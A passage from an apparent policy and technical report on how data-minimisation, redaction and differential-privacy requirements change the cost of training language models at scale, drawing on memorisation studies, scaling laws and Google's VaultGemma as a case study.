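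That projection extends from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion and covers only one of the five filters. Two methods of calculating it agreed closely, but both relied on the same measured crossing points. Mlodozeniec and Frei's work suggests that extrapolations this long are unreliable, so the crossover could plausibly come much earlier or much later. The experiments also left out fine-tuning and newer model designs that activate only part of the network for each token.

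A more basic limitation is that these filters select for quality, whereas legal limits remove text for other reasons and often remove text that developers value, such as books and newspapers. If even shuffled pages are useful to a large model, good journalism presumably is too, but the study did not test that or measure the effect of any particular legal exclusion.

In the meantime, restricted developers can use text that quality filters now discard. RefinedWeb's rules drop 87% of the crawl, so a developer that loses access to newspapers can loosen its filter and train on other pages, which should work better as its compute grows. The shortage is therefore less urgent than one would expect from the figure of 300 trillion tokens.

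The same result implies that legal limits will cost more later. Today, a law that excludes an old forum thread full of personal details often doesn't change the training data, because the quality filter would have dropped the thread anyway. Once developers have enough compute to want the whole crawl, every legal exclusion will remove something they would have used, and they will have no unused data to replace it with.

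### Memorisation and legal exposure

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data. If a model outputs someone's email address, that person has concrete grounds for a legal complaint, which might force costly changes to the model if it succeeds. If memorisation grows with model size, the developer of a large model faces more legal risk from the same text than the developer of a small one, and may have to exclude more text to bring the risk down to the same level.

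There is a good theoretical reason to expect the cost to rise as models grow. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings. These contain no general patterns, so a model can improve only by storing the strings themselves. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold at most 3.6 gigabytes. The researchers mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, and it could store only a tiny fraction of that text.

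A larger model can store more, but a larger dataset spreads that capacity over more text. Capacity per token stays the same if developers increase parameters and text in proportion, but rises if text runs out and parameters keep growing. A shortage of data would therefore also make memorisation worse.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether language models reproduce personal information from their training data. They searched the Pile, a public training dataset of 383 billion tokens, and confirmed by hand that 483 of the items they detected were email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They then gave six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item and checked whether each model reproduced the item exactly.

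| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers without country code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% |

The two largest models reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses. The researchers estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, so even a much lower rate would affect many people. They recommend that developers filter and anonymise their training data aggressively, which would add to the cost of compliance. However, the rate for email and IP addresses did not rise between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and phone numbers show no clear trend. The largest Pythia model in the test is also small by current standards.

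A model can complete a text correctly without having memorised the answer. If the preceding text names Maria Rossi and gives her employer's website, a capable model can guess her email address without having encountered it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each answer the prompt already revealed. They tested three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages.

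Larger models completed more of the email addresses correctly, with the rate rising from 0.23% to 0.75% to 1.08%. But on average, about 90% of a correctly completed address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50% for the failures. When the researchers kept only prompts that overlapped with less than half the address, the success rate fell close to zero. Most of the apparent growth in memorisation probably came from larger models being better at guessing.

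Subramani and colleagues did not control for such clues, so some of their 20% probably came from guessing too. It is hard to say how much, because the two studies used different models and their raw success rates differ almost twentyfold. A correct guess may be as unwelcome to the person concerned as a memorised address, but removing the address from the training data would not have prevented the guess. This weakens the case for stricter limits on what larger models train on.

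Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that larger models reveal more names. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used private German hospital records that the original models had almost certainly never trained on. Given the text before a patient's or doctor's name, a 12-billion-parameter model completed 51 names correctly before any fine-tuning, while a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family completed 4. In this test, fine-tuning on the records did not increase these numbers, which fell to 40 and 3. The results varied with the model family and the extraction method, and some of the smaller models did reveal more names after fine-tuning.

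Developers can also reduce memorisation without making their models smaller. Google's report on *VaultGemma* (2025), a model trained with differential privacy, compares memorisation across generations of its Gemma models. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. All the versions without differential privacy showed some memorisation, but the rate fell from one generation to the next. The report attributes this fall to changes in model design and training. The test covered text in general, so it does not show that the models memorised less personal information.

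*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that within a model family, the memorisation rate rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters doubles. Across families, more capable models did not always have higher rates. But the total number of memorised passages could grow even when removing duplicates lowered the rate, because newer models train on much more text. A single memorised passage can be enough for a complaint, so a developer's legal exposure depends more on the total than on the rate.

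## The case that the answer depends on how the duty is read

The arguments for falling and for rising costs both depend on unexamined assumptions about how much text the law removes. Data minimisation does not specify an amount, so its cost depends on how regulators and courts interpret the word "necessary". Under some interpretations the cost rises steeply with scale, under others it stays roughly level, and under one it is zero for a model of any size.

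The interpretation matters because personal data is a broad category. Staab and colleagues point out that the GDPR covers any information that someone could link, directly or indirectly, to an identifiable person, including IP addresses and online behaviour. Publicly available information can count too, so the duty could cover much of the web.

### Fewer records, less detail or no identifiers

A developer can read the duty as an instruction to collect fewer records. With web text, that means leaving out whole pages, including anything useful on them. This costs almost nothing while the developer has other pages to substitute, but could cost a great deal once text runs short. The privacy benefit is uneven, because people whose pages stay in the dataset get no protection. Staab and colleagues note that if the training budget stays the same, the model trains on each remaining page more often,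 which makes memorisation more likely. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues also found that removing some people's details can lead a model to memorise other people's (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025).

Under another reading, the duty is to keep less detail about each person. In web text, a developer could replace "born in Ulm on 14 March 1987" with "born in southern Germany in the 1980s". The developer keeps every page and nearly every token, but the model learns vaguer facts. This kind of rewriting is hard to automate. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that chooses whether to keep, generalise or delete each personal detail in a user's prompt, and finds that language models are poor at predicting how little detail a task needs. That work concerns prompts, and there is little evidence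 on what it would cost to pretrain a model on text generalised this way.

The least demanding reading is that developers should strip identifiers from text they have already collected, replacing names, phone numbers, email addresses and the like with placeholders or invented substitutes. This removes the fewest tokens, and some developers already do it. But this reading is also the least certain to satisfy the law, because a description can identify someone without naming them.

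### What redaction costs

One of the few direct tests in pretraining comes from *KLUE* (2021), which built a set of Korean language tests and trained models to evaluate on them. The researchers searched their training text for 16 kinds of identifier with a standard format, such as phone numbers, email addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with realistic fakes. This changed 1.2% of the full collection. They then pretrained a 110-million-parameter model twice on part of the collection, once with the original text and once with the identifiers replaced.

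| Test | Original text | Identifiers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 81.6 | 78.5 |
| Finding names, places and dates | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Relations between people and organisations | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| Grammatical structure | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Keeping track of a dialogue | 47.1 | 46.2 |

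The researchers considered the losses minimal. The two largest are 3.1 and 2.5 points, surprisingly large for such a small change to the text. Some of the difference may be chance, because each version has only one set of scores. The list of identifiers also left out people's names, which are more common than bank account numbers and matter more to the meaning of a passage.

In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) removed much more, including names, places, organisations, dates and times. They fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2, on redacted text and tested them on redacted questions. Scores fell by less than 2.2% on average. Redaction did not make it harder to judge whether a film review was positive, but it lowered BART's score from 74.9 to 57.7 on a test that required finding an answer within a passage.

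The researchers also gave redacted questions to larger, normally trained models. In one set of puzzles, seven people swap objects and the model must work out who ends up with what. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved all of the original puzzles but only 4.8% of the redacted ones, because every person had become the same placeholder. When the researchers left the names in and redacted only places, organisations and dates, it solved 93%. These tests remove information from the question itself, so they probably overstate the harm of the same redaction in training. The results still suggest that developers should replace each name with a consistent pseudonym instead of a generic tag, so that the model can follow who did what.

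The harm to performance was clearer in text full of personal details. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-2 Large after fine-tuning it on European Court of Human Rights cases, with and without scrubbing 21 kinds of identifier. Attacks recovered 23% of the personal details from the ordinary model and none from the scrubbed one. Perplexity was 16 for the scrubbed model and 14 for the ordinary one with personal details masked, a loss gap of about 0.13. Without masking, the ordinary model's perplexity was 9, but presumably much of that improvement came from predicting the details that scrubbing is meant to remove.

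*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text in which the researchers had anonymised named entities of every kind, including companies and places, so that the models would rely on evidence supplied by the user instead of remembered facts. Losing those facts would be a serious drawback for a developer of a general assistant. The process still missed 10–13% of the mentions, and the researchers avoided more aggressive anonymisation because it would have damaged the sentences.

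Redaction tools also make the opposite mistake, replacing information that isn't personal. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which presents a Dutch and English training dataset, reports some of these errors in a hand check of 100 documents. *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of redaction tools, adds that the same piece of information can be harmless in one context and sensitive in another, so a fixed list of identifiers will never be quite right.

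Redaction is at least practical at large scale. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with personally identifiable information removed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continues the practice. To measure how redaction affects a model, a developer would also have to train the same model on unredacted text.

Each gap was measured on a single small model, so the results don't establish how the compute multiplier changes with scale. It could stay constant if redaction only makes each token slightly less useful, or rise if redaction makes the text qualitatively different.

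### Stopping when the learning curve flattens

Data protection authorities have given some technical hints about necessity. British guidance mentions choosing only the most useful features, and Norwegian guidance mentions examining learning curves, which show how performance improves with more data. Neither gives a formula, but *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022) proposes one, under which a developer should stop collecting personal data when the expected gain from more of it falls below a threshold.

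The developer collects a small batch of data, trains the model on subsets of different sizes and fits a curve to the results. If the slope is still above the threshold, it collects another batch and repeats these steps. The curve has three stages: an early one with too little data for a reliable model, a middle one where more data steadily helps, and a late one where returns diminish. Shanmugam and colleagues argue that in the late stage a developer would struggle to justify collecting more data as necessary.

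The rule was tested on systems that predict how users will rate films or local businesses. On one dataset of business ratings, a rule with full knowledge of the curve would have stopped after collecting 42% of the data. The rule using the three-part curve stopped at 41%. When it used a single power law plus a constant, the shape the Chinchilla formula gives for data, it overestimated the value of more data and stopped at 53%.

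The choice of threshold had a much larger effect. When the most informative ratings were collected first, cutting the threshold to a fifth of its size moved the ideal stopping point from 21% of the data to 96%. Collecting data this way also placed most of the burden on a few users. For about 20% of users, more data sometimes made the predictions worse, so a rule based on the average can require data from people who gain nothing from it.

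The largest of these datasets, by number of users, covered 5,000 people and 17,400 films. Staab and colleagues found in their 2025 review that studies explicitly about data minimisation had "concentrated almost exclusively on tabular and recommendation datasets". In a table, a developer can count each person's entries, drop a column and retrain cheaply. A web page may mention dozens of people, some only indirectly, and a frontier developer cannot retrain its model after every batch. The developer has usually also scraped the text before training begins, so the rule would limit what it uses more than what it collects. The results for small tables are therefore weak evidence about language models.

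The rule itself is easy to apply to a language model on paper. In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for limited text is B/D^β, so doubling the number of tokens D lowers the loss by

B × D^(−β) × (1 − 2^(−β))

With the constants published in 2022, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 72.5 × D^(−0.28). Collection stops when the result falls below the threshold.

| Threshold (fall in loss per doubling of data) | Stopping point, 2022 constants | Stopping point, 2024 refit |
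|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 trillion tokens | 0.9 trillion tokens |
| 0.01 | 61 trillion tokens | 5.8 trillion tokens |
| 0.005 | 730 trillion tokens | 39 trillion tokens |

With the 2022 constants, halving the threshold from 0.02 to 0.01 permits about 12 times as much text. Halving it again permits more than the estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, so the rule would no longer limit anyone. The calculation does not include the number of parameters, so small and large models would have to stop at the same point. But a later stopping point may be justified for larger models, since they seem able to learn from poor text that small models cannot use.

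The developer's cost depends on how much text it would otherwise have used. The next table uses the 2022 constants and assumes that all the text is personal data, that the developer uses each token once, and that it can compensate only by adding parameters.

| Compute of the unrestricted run (FLOP) | Multiplier at a threshold of 0.02 | Multiplier at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
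| 5 × 10^25 | 44 | 1.0 |
| 5 × 10^26 | no amount of compute is enough | 1.2 |

The cost eventually rises with scale under either threshold, but the regulator's choice of threshold determines when. The limit starts to affect compute-optimal runs at about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP with a threshold of 0.02 and at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP with a threshold of 0.01. Halving the threshold therefore delays the effect until compute has grown another 90-fold, which takes nearly three years at the frontier. Under the 2024 refit, the delay corresponds to a roughly 50-fold increase, and the limits take effect much earlier. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even the 0.01 threshold gives a multiplier of over 100.

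These multipliers are upper estimates. The duty covers only personal data, so a developer could keep adding text that identifies nobody. It could also reuse the text it already had.

Shanmugam and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on users' preferences, or making it small enough that users' experience does not suffer. Frontier model developers would probably want a much smaller threshold than users would, because on the 2022 constants, closing a loss gap of 0.02 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes nearly six times the compute.

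A regulator could also set the threshold as a share of the reducible loss instead of a fixed amount. In a compute-optimal run on the 2022 constants, doubling the text removes about 10% of the reducible loss at every scale. A 5% threshold would therefore never restrict a developer training this way, while a 12% threshold always would, with a constant multiplier of about 1.3. So under the same formula, the cost of the duty can rise with scale, stay constant or disappear, depending on how the regulator writes the rule.

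### The purpose decides what is necessary

Every version of the rule measures gain towards a purpose that the developer states. If that purpose is to build the best possible general model, then any text that lowers the loss is arguably necessary. The threshold is then in effect zero, and the duty puts no burden on the developer. A developer can even make more data necessary by buying more chips, since on the 2022 constants a run with ten times the compute should use about 3.5 times as much text. Shanmugam and colleagues warn of a similar tactic, in which a company acting in bad faith chooses a type of model that needs a large amount of personal data.

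A narrow purpose has the opposite effect. If a developer only wants to sort legal clauses by topic, it has little reason to keep names, because in Pal and colleagues' experiments BART sorted clauses equally well after training on redacted text. The duty would then rule out most of the personal data, but the model would be about as good at its stated task. The developer would lose the chance to sell the same model for other purposes, and that loss could be large for a company whose business is general-purpose models.

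Legal scholars question developers' claim that a general model needs all available data. The GDPR requires purposes to be "specified, explicit" and legitimate, and "the best possible model" may be too vague to qualify. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), minimisation prohibits companies from collecting as much personal data as possible in case it proves useful later. The article also cites the regulation's preamble, which permits processing only if the purpose could not reasonably be achieved by other means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers assemble training datasets for purposes nobody specified when the data was first collected, and that these datasets are "larger than any single purpose requires".

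The strict reading also has difficulties. A developer can answer that its customers pay for generality, which is more specific than a hope that the data will be useful one day. Some scholars fear that strict minimisation would lose considerable social benefits. The GDPR also requires data to be "adequate", which Shanmugam and colleagues take to mean that a developer may sometimes need more data, such as data about groups its dataset under-represents.

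Regulators have so far taken a position between these two. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the European Data Protection Board accepts in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI models if the processing is necessary and meets other conditions. Developers must therefore argue necessity case by case, with no numerical threshold to meet. Staab and colleagues describe a related principle, proportionality, under which a meaningful gain in performance must justify any additional personal data. A learning curve could provide evidence of a gain, but someone still has to decide how large a gain is meaningful.

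The preamble's "other means" test gives the redaction experiments some legal weight. If a model trained on redacted text performs almost as well, the developer will find it hard to argue that the names were necessary, so the duty is likely to be strictest where redaction harms performance least. The GDPR requires the developer to show compliance, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a comparison of models trained with and without the personal details at several sizes. Large developers already run experiments of this kind to plan their training.

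## Whether more compute can make up for privacy noise

Researchers have studied how scale changes the burden of private training more closely than that of redaction or minimisation, and have fitted scaling laws for it. A developer with more compute can reduce the effect of the noise that private training adds by using larger batches of examples, but this stops working unless the data also covers more people.

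### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a modified version of the ordinary training loop. The developer repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a random batch of examples, such as sequences of text.
2. Compute a gradient for each example separately. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would help the model predict that example.
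3. Clip each gradient. If its overall length exceeds a fixed limit, shrink it to the limit.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every number in the average.
6. Use the noisy average to update the parameters.

Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. Software called a privacy accountant calculates the privacy budget ε for the whole run from the amount of noise, batch size, dataset size and number of updates. In practice, a developer usually chooses ε first and uses the accountant to find the least noise that achieves it.

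### Why larger batches help, and when they stop helping

The noise only has to be large enough to hide one example, however many are in the batch, so averaging over more examples shrinks it. The part of the signal that the examples share stays about the same size. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict how well a private model will learn using the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier (the noise on the sum of the gradients, relative to the clipping limit) divided by the batch size. If the noise multiplier stays the same, doubling the batch halves the ratio.

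With a fixed number of people, however, the noise multiplier can't stay the same. Part of each person's protection comes from appearing in only a few batches, chosen at random. Larger batches include each person more often, so the developer has to add more noise to keep the same ε. Eventually the extra noise cancels the dilution, and the noise-batch ratio settles at a level roughly proportional to

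√T / (N × ε)

where T is the number of updates and N the number of people. The batch size has dropped out, so making batches larger still achieves nothing.

Suppose a developer has data from 100 million people and trains for 16,000 updates at ε = 1. Each tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the compute by ten. By a rough calculation, raising the batch size from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts the noise-batch ratio about sixfold, going from 100,000 to 1 million cuts it by about a third, and going from 1 million to 10 million cuts it by less than 1%.

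The same noise-batch ratio also harms larger models more. Clipping fixes the total length of the signal however many parameters the model has, but the noise affects every parameter. According to *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026), the noise relative to the signal grows with the square root of the network's width. A network four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, therefore has twice as much noise relative to the signal.

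Changing the learning rate (the size of each update) can't fix this, because it scales signal and noise alike. Wang and colleagues tune the learning rate on a small private model and transfer it to a wider one. This avoids tuning the wider model directly but doesn't remove any noise. They also point out that a model can still learn something useful when the noise is larger than the signal. The largest models they tested were of the GPT-2 type.

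### A scaling law for private training

To measure the combined effect, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The models had 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 noise levels and also trained models without noise.

"Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models" kept the actual batch at 1,024 sequences and measured the loss at different noise-batch ratios (the amount of privacy noise relative to batch size). It then used a privacy accountant to work out which combinations of number of people, batch size and ε would produce each ratio, so it didn't need a separate experiment for every combination. This let it estimate the loss for batches of hundreds of thousands of sequences, which would have taken a great deal of compute to run. For each compute budget, it searched for the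 model size, batch size and number of updates that gave the lowest loss.

The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones trained with the same compute. With 10^22 FLOP, the best private model had about 10^8 parameters, while ordinary scaling laws give about 10^10. A private developer uses most of its compute for large batches. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was usually 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in ordinary training.

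More compute helped only up to a limit, which depended on the number of people and on ε. The table shows the lowest loss in each setting and, for ε = 1, the compute at which gains stopped. These losses are for predicting hidden words, so they aren't comparable with the Chinchilla figures.

| People | Loss at ε = 1 | Loss at ε = 4 | Loss at ε = 16 | Loss at ε = 64 | Compute at which gains stop, ε = 1 (FLOP) | Best model size, ε = 1 |
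|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 | 2.8 × 10^17 | 4.6 million |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 17 million |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 130 million |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 330 million |

For 100 million people at ε = 1, the paper gives two different figures for the compute at which private training stops improving. The main text puts it near 10^20 FLOP, with a model of 114 million parameters. The appendix figure, which the table uses, is about 50 times higher. The curve may be so close to flat by then that the exact stopping point is hard to define. Either figure is a small fraction of the compute that frontier developers now use.

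Some of the extra compute that private training needs is due to inexperience and should fall as developers learn. McKenna and colleagues found that their best configurations needed 5 to 100 times less compute than typical ones to reach similar performance and privacy. In one comparison at 10^19 FLOP, the configuration closest to ordinary practice did very badly for most values of ε because it used a large model and small batches.

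### When the cost falls and when it rises

The penalty for strict privacy shrinks as the training data covers more people. Tightening ε from 64 to 1 raises the best achievable loss by 3.1 with 1 million people, but by only 0.16 with a billion. A developer that increases both compute and the number of people in the data can therefore bring a private model's loss closer to that of a weakly protected one.

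Part of this narrowing may be an artefact of the model sizes tested. With a billion people, the models at every ε may have been close to the best that BERT models of those sizes could do. If so, larger models would show differences that these did not. A gap of 0.16 can also take a lot of compute to close when little reducible loss remains.

If only compute grows, the private model stops improving while an unrestricted model keeps improving. The extra compute the private model needs to match the unrestricted one rises without limit, and at some point no amount is enough. A hard cap on the supply of text has the same effect.

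Raising ε improves performance but weakens privacy protection. In the table, 10 million people at ε = 64 and 100 million people at ε = 4 both give a loss of 1.66, so a tenfold increase in people lowers loss about as much as a 16-fold increase in ε. At ε = 4, one person's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 55, while at ε = 64 the limit is about 6 × 10^27. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against an attacker testing whether someone is in the data, the best balance between tokens and parameters was still closer to that at ε = 1 than to that of ordinary training.

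McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well might take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and roughly 10^23 FLOP. Without privacy, similar compute would suit a model of about 20 billion parameters. Few companies hold text from a billion people. An ε of 10 also still allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000.

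The number of people whose data is used would have to grow quickly to keep up with compute. At ε = 1, each tenfold increase in people, from 1 million to 10 million and then to 100 million, raised the useful amount of compute about 140-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has at the frontier, the number of people has to double roughly every year to keep all of it useful. Extending the trend to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known training run, gives about 20 billion people, more than twice the world's population. This is a crude extrapolation over five orders of magnitude from small models of an old design, and a higher ε or better methods would reduce the figure, but it still suggests that frontier developers would run out of people.

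The cheapest way to make private training work better at a given ε is to collect data about more people, but this conflicts with data minimisation, which requires developers to collect only what they need. A developer might argue that the extra people's data is necessary to protect everyone else in the dataset, but a regulator might not accept this.

### VaultGemma as a test

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is the best test of these predictions. It has 1 billion parameters and was trained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε ≤ 2. Google first refined how it fit the scaling law, for instance by trying seven learning rates for each configuration. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the approach works beyond BERT, since VaultGemma predicts the next token and is larger than any model in the earlier experiments.

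Each update used 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 530 million tokens. Over 100,000 updates, this comes to 53 trillion tokens and about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, so training made about four passes over it.

Without privacy noise, that compute would be enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, took about twice as much. Google used it to train a 1-billion-parameter model with privacy noise, which performs much like GPT-2 from 2019. The table shows four of the benchmark results.

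| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a passage) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained without privacy noise. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion training tokens, which implies about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. VaultGemma therefore used about 26 times as much compute and still scored lower on every test in the table. Private training would need more than 26 times Gemma 3 1B's compute to match its scores, if it could match them at all.

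The comparison is imperfect because Gemma 3 has newer training data and also learned from a larger model's predictions. This technique, called distillation, improves small models, and the 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP doesn't include the larger model's compute. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 is closer to VaultGemma in training data. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports training it on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirteenth of VaultGemma's compute.

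This model also outperformed VaultGemma in a test of factual accuracy by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026). They asked models to write Wikipedia articles on given topics and measured the percentage of claims that the real articles supported.

| Topic | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
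| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on science, even though the real articles date from after 2020 and were probably in VaultGemma's training data but not in GPT-2's. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, repeating each fact up to 60 times per pass for 15 passes. GPT-2 learned none of them at ε of 13 or below. That experiment was much smaller than a pretraining run, so the exact thresholds won't carry over. But it helps explain VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score, because DP-SGD hides information that appears in only a few examples, whether it is private or just rare.

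In its announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google says the model is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That lag is far longer than the two months implied by a multiplier of 1.3.

FLOP counts may also understate the resources that private training needs. McKenna and colleagues argue that clipping and adding noise require few extra operations, but *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that computing a separate gradient for each example takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. VaultGemma's developers handled this by spreading each batch over 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time in 64 successive rounds. They also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that they could use larger batches.

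### One sequence is not one person

In Google's memorisation test of its Gemma models, VaultGemma was the only one with no detectable memorisation. This is a benefit, but VaultGemma doesn't necessarily protect each person in its training data, because its privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately.

According to Google's announcement, the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide one that occurs in many. Someone's home address might appear in a court record, a news report and several forum posts. The guarantee limits what the model learns from each of these, but it can learn much more from all of them together.

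Copies of the same text cause the same problem. Google gave its better sources more weight, so the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats every copy as a separate unit. For seven copies, the standard rule for groups raises the limit from ε = 2 to ε = 14, so the text can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 1.2 million, instead of about 7. This is a worst-case limit, and a more careful calculation might give a lower one.

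In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for memorised text where the privacy guarantee is weakest, using 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage.

| Model | Passages whose next 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
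| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

Private training reduced memorisation of repeated text by about 30% compared with ordinary models of similar size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. Diwan and colleagues also made 200 simple requests for contact details and received real people's information twice. They couldn't confirm that it came from the training data, so this is weaker evidence.

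A guarantee for each sequence also gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains. A developer could in theory convert the guarantee into one for each person by allowing for the largest number of sequences anyone contributed, but *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) calls the resulting increase in ε "prohibitive".

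Protecting each person from the start is better. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes computing one gradient from each user's text and clipping that, instead of clipping each sequence's gradient separately. A simpler option, in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), is to keep only one piece of text from each user. Both require knowing who wrote each text. A company usually knows this about messages on its own service, but not about text scraped from the web.

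Protecting each person instead of each sequence also reduces model performance, because there are fewer people than sequences. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make up about 12.7 billion sequences. If a billion people had written them, switching to a guarantee for each person would reduce N about 13-fold. The noise-batch ratio would then settle at a level about 13 times higher, making the model worse. VaultGemma's scores therefore understate how much performance would be lost by giving every person the same protection.

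Even a guarantee for each author wouldn't fully match data protection law, which protects the people a text describes. Removing everything someone wrote doesn't remove what their doctor, employer or former partner wrote about them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that private information in language has no clear boundaries, so withholding any one unit of data can't guarantee privacy. The ideal unit would be a secret, wherever it appears, but nobody knows how to mark every secret in trillions of tokens.

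Google advertises that *VaultGemma* "helps ensure privacy compliance". It may help, since the model is less likely to reveal what it learned from any one page. But a regulator would need to know how many training sequences mention a particular person to judge how well the model protects them, and the developer usually can't provide that number.

### A lower limit on the noise

A theoretical result from January 2026 rules out one way of reducing the cost. A developer might hope that with enough data, each person becomes so hard to find that the noise multiplier can shrink almost to zero. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that this barely happens. For one pass through the data with M updates, the noise multiplier must be at least

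1 / √(2 ln M)

If the noise is below this limit, an attacker who sees every noisy update can tell fairly reliably whether a given person's data was included. The limit falls slowly as the number of updates, M, grows, from 0.24 for 5,000 updates to 0.17 for 23 million.

Meeting the limit does not ensure strong privacy. In an example with 50,000 images and batches of 128, noise exactly at the limit gave an ε of at least 19.5 after a single pass. It also lowered an image classifier's accuracy after ten passes to 40.4%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training. For a text model of 136 million parameters that sorted news stories by topic, the noise lowered accuracy after 25 passes from 91.4% to 82.6%.

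However, the limit applies to the noise multiplier before the developer divides it by the batch size, so larger batches can still dilute the noise. With batches of 512 images instead of 128, the classifier's accuracy after ten passes fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%, even though the noise multiplier was slightly higher. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614, well above the limit of about 0.22 for a run with its number of updates per pass, and its batches were about a thousand times larger than those in the image experiment. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the private scaling laws, and it confirms that developers need large batches to train models privately.

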